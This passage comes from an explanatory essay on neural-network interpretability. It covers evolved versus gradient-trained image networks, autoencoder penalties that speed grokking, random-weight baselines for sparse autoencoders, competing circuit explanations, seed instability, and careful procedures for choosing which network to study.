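Kumar and colleagues see this history as the explanation for the difference, not a flaw in the comparison. The evolved weights show that the same layers can hold a well-organised solution, which gradient descent didn't find. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that open-ended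 exploration matters more than evolution itself, although a bigger network isn't necessarily more fractured.

A writer for the Emerging Scholars blog (2025) doubts that evolution generally produces unified and factored representations. In people and other large animals, many genes influence many traits, which sounds more like entanglement. The objection works well against a broad claim about evolution, but less well against a claim about Picbreeder, where people did the selecting.

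Repeating the whole process would help show whether the three networks are typical. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures instead of people. But it was designed to recreate the original's conditions, not necessarily the quality of its representations. Some older evidence suggests that the three aren't isolated cases. According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that Picbreeder networks commonly had separate controls for features such as an apple's size and its stem.

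The wiring may explain part of the difference. When Kumar and colleagues trained the skull's original wiring from random weights, training got stuck on all three seeds and failed to reproduce the skull. Do and colleagues had more success when they kept the evolved wiring within a layered network, sampled new values for the other weights and trained the network with Adam. Some of its units were symmetric, but it was still less organised than the evolved network.

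They then tried to find good wiring without evolution. Starting from a trained network, they found pairs of units in the same layer whose images were nearly the same, removed one unit from each pair, retrained the rest and repeated. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer shapes and more symmetry. Three standard ways of removing weights or units scored zero on all three pictures at the same final size, so sparsity alone wasn't enough.

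The score also depended on depth. With everything else fixed, it peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly with more or fewer. The method also produced symmetric units for some pictures from outside Picbreeder, but worked less well on scenes with several objects or varied backgrounds.

One of their results favours premise 3. Networks trained with an algorithm called Muon reached a lower training loss than the same networks trained with Adam, and they also scored higher. The networks that fit the training data better were therefore better organised by this measure, although the change of algorithm may have affected their organisation in ways other than by improving the fit.

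Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that at the ideal width and depth, nearly all low-loss solutions are well organised, so training has to find one. But their formula gives only an upper limit on the share that are well organised. For a picture made from three components with two inputs each, the limit at the ideal size is 6 × 5 × 4 / 6³, or about 56%.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues more generally, without experiments, that training only to minimise prediction error leaves the internal code undetermined, in the same way as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. This explains why fractured solutions are possible, but not why gradient descent would tend to produce them.

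### From one skull to a language model

Training a network to draw one skull does little to make it learn what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually switches to a shared, symmetric representation. Do and colleagues trained a single network on three unrelated pictures, and its orderly units disappeared. But those pictures share much less structure than a collection of skulls, so this result doesn't settle what would happen with skulls.

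Evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody can see a unit's response to every possible text. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it had separate methods for counting different things. GPT-4 got such questions right, but we can't tell from correct answers alone whether its training merged the methods or just covered more cases.

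Some language models do seem to have orderly representations. Sheppard and colleagues point to work by Goodfire, Anthropic and others, who found that models arrange counts, days of the week and colours along smooth, simple shapes in activation space. They suggest that models may represent topics well when training data is plentiful and badly when it is sparse. If so, it would be misleading to give one overall judgment of a model's representations.

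### Training a network to have regular units

Sheppard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find more regular solutions if the loss rewarded them. Their method, the *unified factored organizer* (UFO), trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network then has to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress.

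In one version, the autoencoder works on one hidden unit at a time. Let rₖ be the list of unit k's activations on the n inputs in a batch, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r̂ₖ be the reconstruction. With K units, the penalty is the average squared error,

L_aux = (1/Kn) Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖²,

and the main network minimises

L = L_task + λ L_aux.

For the butterfly, each list has 65,536 activations, one per pixel, and the autoencoder compresses it through a layer of two units. The autoencoder also receives the layer and function type of the unit that produced the list. The rescaling prevents the main network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations. Because a strong penalty early on could stop the network from learning the picture at all, λ stays at zero for the first 1,000 steps and then rises gradually to 0.1.

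The autoencoder also needs training. If it trained on all the activations, it would gradually learn to reconstruct the irregular ones, and the penalty on them would fade. Sheppard and colleagues therefore use a *selective update*. For each hidden unit, the autoencoder learns only from the inputs it already reconstructs best. For the butterfly, these are the best-reconstructed 25% of pixels. The penalty on the main network still covers all the inputs.

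Another version compresses a whole layer's activations on one input at a time. Each list has only one number per neuron in the layer, so this version is more practical for large datasets.

Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetric units than ordinary training did. In the per-unit version, many units were near-copies of one another, while in the per-layer version, many units showed the butterfly's main shape. The copies make it hard to call the per-unit network unified, since a unified network should represent each regularity once. Results varied with the seed, and some runs produced a poor butterfly. The researchers again judged the units by eye.

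The penalised networks still drew the butterfly, although they reproduced its small body slightly less well. So gradient descent can reach more regular solutions with nearly the same output, but low loss on the picture wasn't enough to select them. Someone choosing the network with the lowest error would probably have kept the irregular one.

### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues used the division task described in the discussion of grokking to test whether regularity is useful. The median run over eight seeds took 98,000 steps to reach 99% validation accuracy with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the most effective penalty. All eight runs with that penalty reached 99%.

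They also tried an autoencoder that learned from all the activations and one that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 99%:

| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective update | Learns from everything | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
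| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The selective update was the fastest in every row, which is good evidence that what the autoencoder learns matters. But the twelvefold gain came from making attention weights regular. Penalising hidden units reduced the number of steps by only a factor of two to three, and one of the eight runs with the per-unit penalty didn't succeed within the 150,000 steps allowed.

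For whole layers of hidden units, even an untrained autoencoder cut the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000. Much of the gain from autoencoders may therefore come from forcing the activations to vary in only a few ways, rather than from a learned model of regularity.

The gains are also measured in training steps, and each step takes more computation because there is a second network to run and train. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the penalties by trial and error and compared them with a single strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the best penalty reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs failed to generalise within four million steps. The penalty on single hidden units worked in only one of eight runs.

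These results support a link between regular representations and generalisation, at least in a small task with a simple underlying rule. They don't show that the faster networks ended up more accurate, since the ordinary runs also reached 99%. The penalty also doesn't necessarily give each factor its own unit. An autoencoder can compress a rotated layer about as well as the original, so the per-layer version does little to favour separated factors over mixed ones. The per-unit version depends on what each unit does, but a unit that mixes two factors in a simple, regular way could still be easy to compress.

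## Telling a real finding from an accident of one network

Suppose a researcher studying one trained shape network finds a hidden unit that is active only for red drawings. Training on this task may reliably produce such a unit. But the unit could also be a fluke of this run, it could have existed before training, or "red" could be only one of several labels that fit it equally well. Each possibility needs a different check.

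### Structure that predates training

A network with random weights can already contain colour detectors. Suppose each of a layer's 64 units takes a random weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values and passes it through a ReLU. Each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. A pure red pixel activates a unit only if the unit's weight for red is positive, and likewise for green and blue. Exactly one of the three weights is positive with probability 3/8, so about 24 of the 64 units respond to shapes of one colour and ignore the other two. (The white background may also activate a unit, but equally for all three colours.) Some of these units can accurately be called red detectors, even though the network has not learned to detect red.

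Real networks show a similar effect. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered the activations of an early layer in a ResNet50 that classifies small photographs. The clusters were easier to interpret than the layer's 256 units, because the images that activated a cluster most strongly were more alike. But the clusters had the same kind of advantage in an untrained network, so the advantage alone is not evidence that training stored features in directions across several units. Training mainly changed what the units and clusters responded to. Before training, an image's colour was a good guide to whether it would activate them, and afterwards its category was a better guide.

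The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features in language models. They rebuild a layer's activations h as a weighted sum of directions,

ĥ = Wz + b,

where z is a long list of numbers, called latents, and only a few of them are nonzero for any input. Researchers hope that each latent has one meaning even when the layer's own units have several.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, another language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent, then used that explanation to predict which words in new examples would activate it. In the larger models, explanations for the random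 copies scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every word, so the test does not give every network a high score.

One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since any word or topic is absent from most sentences. If an input x is a mixture of a few active properties, x = Dz, then a random layer turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

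In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words than in the random copies, where they responded to only one or a few. This suggests that the trained models contained more abstract features, though the average explanation score did not reflect the difference. The gap between trained and random models was also larger for the smallest models, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found that autoencoders recovered much more from trained networks than from random ones.

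Training more seeds wouldn't expose this kind of false positive, because the structure comes from the data and appears in every run. The researcher has to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Matching the size of those weights to the trained ones, layer by layer, makes the test stricter. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, copies made this way resembled the trained model more closely than the model's actual starting weights did.

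### Several explanations for one network

A researcher can also describe a trained network correctly and still have no reason to prefer that description to the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative descriptions of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, the "red or square, but not both" rule from earlier.

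They first looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. They found 85. Then they tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for drawings that are neither red nor square, 0.4 for those that are only square, 0.5 for those that are only red, and 1 for red squares. The researcher has to decide which activations count as "on":

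- With a cutoff of 0.2, the unit computes "red or square".
- With a cutoff of 0.45, it computes "red".
- With a cutoff of 0.75, it computes "red and square".

The labels in a circuit also have to fit together, so that the gates in one layer produce the gates in the next, but an average of 536 sets of labels still worked for each circuit, or 45,543 across all circuits. Some of these sets are related, since a few ambiguous units can produce a large count. For example, six units with three possible labels each would allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations. But Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible with one another.

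Working in the other direction, they also wrote down two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of units that could be carrying out each formula's steps. They tested each group causally, by changing it to represent a different intermediate value and checking that the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula, so intervening on the network didn't settle which algorithm it used.

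Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Task complexity strongly predicted uniqueness, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to it. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway with many redundant circuits.

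These are toy networks, and nobody can count every explanation of a large one. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They suggest that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But to claim that a unit is the network's red detector, a researcher has to rule out the alternatives by testing other labels on it, such as "red or square", even after "red" fits.

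### When the tool varies

Sparse autoencoders also start from random seeds, so two researchers can study the same network and find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They matched the latents of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30% of them. For a much smaller model, autoencoders with 32,768 latents shared 42%. When they compared nine seeds for the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

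A latent with a good explanation may not reappear in another autoencoder. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

Some latents are much more stable than others, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few latents were near that figure. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The average may be higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because these autoencoders had only 16,384 latents, and smaller autoencoders tend to share a larger fraction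 of their latents.

Removing stable latents from the reconstruction also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns, such as fragments of words.

The unstable latents pointed in different directions from seed to seed, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. Similarly, the two networks in the 45-degree example share a plane but use different axes. A claim about the region could therefore hold for every seed even if a claim about one latent held for only one seed.

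*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can function alike without learning reproducible features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. It adds that few comparisons between types of autoencoder properly account for variation between seeds, so some reported advantages may be no larger than the differences produced by retraining with another seed.

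### Showing the tidiest run

Researchers introduce another error when they inspect many seeds and publish the one that looks best. Suppose an accurate shape network has an independent 30% chance of containing a clean unit for each of red, green and blue. A typical run then has about one clean colour unit, and only 0.3³ = 2.7% of runs have all three. A researcher who inspects 20 seeds has a 1 − 0.973²⁰ = 42% chance of finding at least one run with all three. A picture of that run would suggest that networks learn a separate unit for each colour, although 97% of them don't.

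The picture could be entirely accurate, since the units really are clean and would pass any test on new drawings. The mistake is to treat the run as typical, and readers can't spot it unless they know how many seeds the researcher inspected. If the researcher trained 20 more networks, there would be a 58% chance that none of them had all three units. Searching through many layers, checkpoints or autoencoders creates the same problem, because each is another chance for an accidental pattern to appear.

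### Whether the network needs the unit

A unit can be clear and appear in every run, yet contribute little to the network's answers. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means silencing the unit and checking what the network can no longer do. But the result can mislead if several units do the same job. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 for red drawings and 0 for others, and the next layer answers "red" if their sum is above 0.5. Silencing only one of them changes no answers, but silencing both leaves the network unable to recognise red. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use them.

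Overall accuracy can also hide the damage done by ablating, or silencing, a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a study in which silencing a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes but often raised it on others, leaving overall accuracy about the same. They also point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to *learn* a selective unit, because the rest of the network developed with that unit in place.

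Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They minimised

L = L_task − αS,

where S is the average class selectivity of the hidden units. A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. The researchers trained 20 seeds for each setting and used the peak checkpoint of each run.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower test accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only around 2%. In another network, trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

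The penalty could have only rotated the selective directions away from the units, as Bau and colleagues did by hand in AlexNet. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those sums too. The effect on accuracy differs between studies, however. Ranadive and colleagues' networks became less accurate when trained with a similar penalty from the start.

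But a unit can have low class selectivity without mixing the factors. If the perfect red detector from earlier had an activation of 2 for red drawings and 1 for others, it would still isolate red, but its selectivity would fall from 0.6 to 0.23. The experiments are strong evidence that accurate networks don't need units that favour one class, but much weaker evidence that they don't need separate units for colour and shape.

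*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests checking the features of sparse autoencoders for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and the same checks work for hidden units. If a unit is the network's red detector, silencing it should stop the network from recognising red. Switching it on for a blue square should change the answer to "red square", leaving the shape the same. Several units may do the same job, so a researcher should also silence groups of similar units before deciding that any one of them is unimportant.

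### A procedure for choosing networks

Someone who wants to learn how networks *generally* solve a task shouldn't let a network's tidiness or its lead in accuracy decide whether it gets studied. For the shape network, the procedure could go like this:

1. Set an accuracy floor before looking inside any network. A run that failed to learn the task can't show how networks solve it, but small differences between successful runs are mostly luck. With 1,000 validation drawings and about 2% errors, a floor one percentage point below the usual score excludes failed runs and keeps nearly all the others.

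2. Train several seeds and keep every run above the floor. The number of seeds limits how general the claim can be. If ten out of ten runs have a red unit, up to 26% of all runs could still lack one, because a property that 74% of runs have would turn up in all ten about 5% of the time. With 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10%.

3. Decide what counts as a red unit, search for one using one set of drawings, and measure its clarity on another. Otherwise the best score will be partly luck. Suppose runs differ in true clarity with a standard deviation of 0.03, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of ten runs will score about 0.077 above average, but only about 0.028 above average on new drawings. Neither set should include the validation drawings, since the researcher has already used those to choose the checkpoint.

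4. Apply the same search to networks with random weights. If they contain equally clean red units, the finding is about the data or the design of the network.

5. Report the score of every run, including those without a red unit. An average can hide a small group of failures, like the one in nineteen networks with poor attention in Haab and colleagues' simplest task.

6. Repeat the finding on other seeds and on checkpoints just before and after the peak. In a different run, the researcher has to look for a unit that does the same thing, because unit numbers don't correspond. If the unit is missing from the neighbouring checkpoints, it may be a passing effect of the last few updates. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history, though, so five of them are much weaker evidence than five seeds.

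Few researchers can afford to train a large language model ten times. They can still vary the autoencoder's seed, the data and the checkpoint, and limit their conclusions to the model they studied.

### The peak, the median and other choices

When a researcher needs a single network, for example to trace a circuit by hand, the best way to choose it depends on what they want to claim.

| Way to choose | What it favours | Best use |
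|---|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | High accuracy, and some luck | Explaining the network people will use |
| Median seed | Typical accuracy | Illustrating an ordinary run |
| Agreement between runs | Units that recur | Finding separated factors without labels |
| Search within the Rashomon set | Clarity at nearly the best loss | Learning what accurate networks can look like |
| Training for sparsity | Few connections or few active units | Explaining one network in detail |

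Kwon and colleagues studied the network from a median seed to avoid a lucky run. They shuffled the brain readings between sensors within a window of about 100 milliseconds, and accuracy fell most, by 4.8%, when the window was centred 242 milliseconds after the digit appeared. They repeated the shuffling ten times, but on the same network, so their error bars don't include variation between seeds. Every network receives the same time points, so they could have run the analysis on all ten seeds without matching hidden units between networks.

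A network with median accuracy doesn't necessarily have median clarity. If the correlation between accuracy and clarity is 0.12, as in one of Haab and colleagues' tasks, holding accuracy fixed reduces the standard deviation of clarity by less than 1%. Choosing the network with median accuracy is then almost like choosing a level of clarity at random. The network is still only one example, but a fairer one than the network with the clearest representations.

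### Agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed choosing the run that agrees best with the others. They assume that networks which separate the factors resemble one another, while those that mix the factors do so in different ways. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, has four steps:

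1. Train the same kind of autoencoder from many seeds, for each of several settings.
2. Compare each network with others that have the same settings. For every pair of units, one from each network, measure how similarly they respond to the same inputs, ignoring the sign.
3. Give two networks a high score if each unit in one has a single strong match in the other. For each unit, this means taking its highest similarity, squaring it, and dividing by the sum of its similarities to all the units in the other network. Average the results over all the units that carry information.
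4. Give each network the median of its scores against the others.

With correlation as the measure of similarity, two of the plain networks from earlier score 1, even if their units are in a different order. For a plain network and one rotated by 45 degrees, every similarity is 0.71, so the score is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. But two networks that are both rotated by 45 degrees also score 1, although each of their units mixes the two factors equally.

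The method therefore fails if training produces the same mixture every time. Duan and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect the mixtures to vary in variational autoencoders, the type of network they studied, but they warn that this may not hold for other networks. Across 5,400 of these autoencoders, their ranking performed about as well as measures that use the known factors. Unlike those measures, it doesn't penalise a network for using an alternative set of factors, such as splitting colour into hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue.

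For classifiers, agreement between networks is weaker evidence. Every caption-matching model that Schaffer and colleagues tested scored the background higher than the object, so networks can agree on a pattern that misleads anyone interpreting them. Structure in the data can also make networks agree, which is another reason to check networks with random weights.

The method also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) notes that researchers usually compute the ranking on sets of 5 to 50 networks. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) describes another label-free method, which compares how pairs of networks change during training.

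### Searching among equally good networks

The Rashomon set contains every network of a given kind whose loss is within a small margin of the best. Training ten seeds gives a researcher at most ten members of this set, all of them networks that ordinary training tends to reach. A more thorough search would look for the clearest network in the set, by maximising clarity while keeping the loss below

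L_best + ε,

where ε is the margin. Researchers can list the whole set for some very simple models, such as small decision trees, but not for neural networks. What they can do is add a term for clarity to the training loss, train with several strengths of that term, and discard any network that exceeds the margin. Leavitt and Morcos did something similar when they varied α, although they watched accuracy instead of loss. Sheppard and colleagues' penalty on irregular units is another way to search.

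The search can find a clear network that ordinary training would almost never produce, which helps someone who plans to use that network. But showing the tidiest of 20 seeds is poor evidence about networks in general, and showing the result of this search is worse, because the search is much more powerful. Braun and colleagues' digit classifier with elephant-shaped activations had the same training loss as the original, so requiring the same loss does little to limit what a search can find.

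Searching for the *least* clear network is more informative about premise 2. Finding an equally good network with thoroughly mixed units would show that low loss doesn't require separate units for colour and shape. If even the least clear network within the margin had separate units, that would be good evidence that low loss requires them. Failing to find a mixed network is weaker evidence, since the search might have missed one.

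### Training for sparsity

The last option is to train a network in a way that makes it easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed every part of a model that wasn't needed for a particular task.

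One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task is simple enough to describe in full. One unit detects quotation marks, and another represents whether they are single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

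For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can recover some of the lost performance, but the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

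A small circuit may not be the only one that fits, because sparsity and uniqueness are only weakly related in small networks. It also doesn't show how an ordinary model closes quotation marks, since the sparse model may use a different method. Gao and colleagues have therefore begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with extra connections that translate activations between the two. A researcher can then change a feature in the sparse model and test whether the corresponding change affects the ordinary model in the same way. The results from this approach are preliminary.
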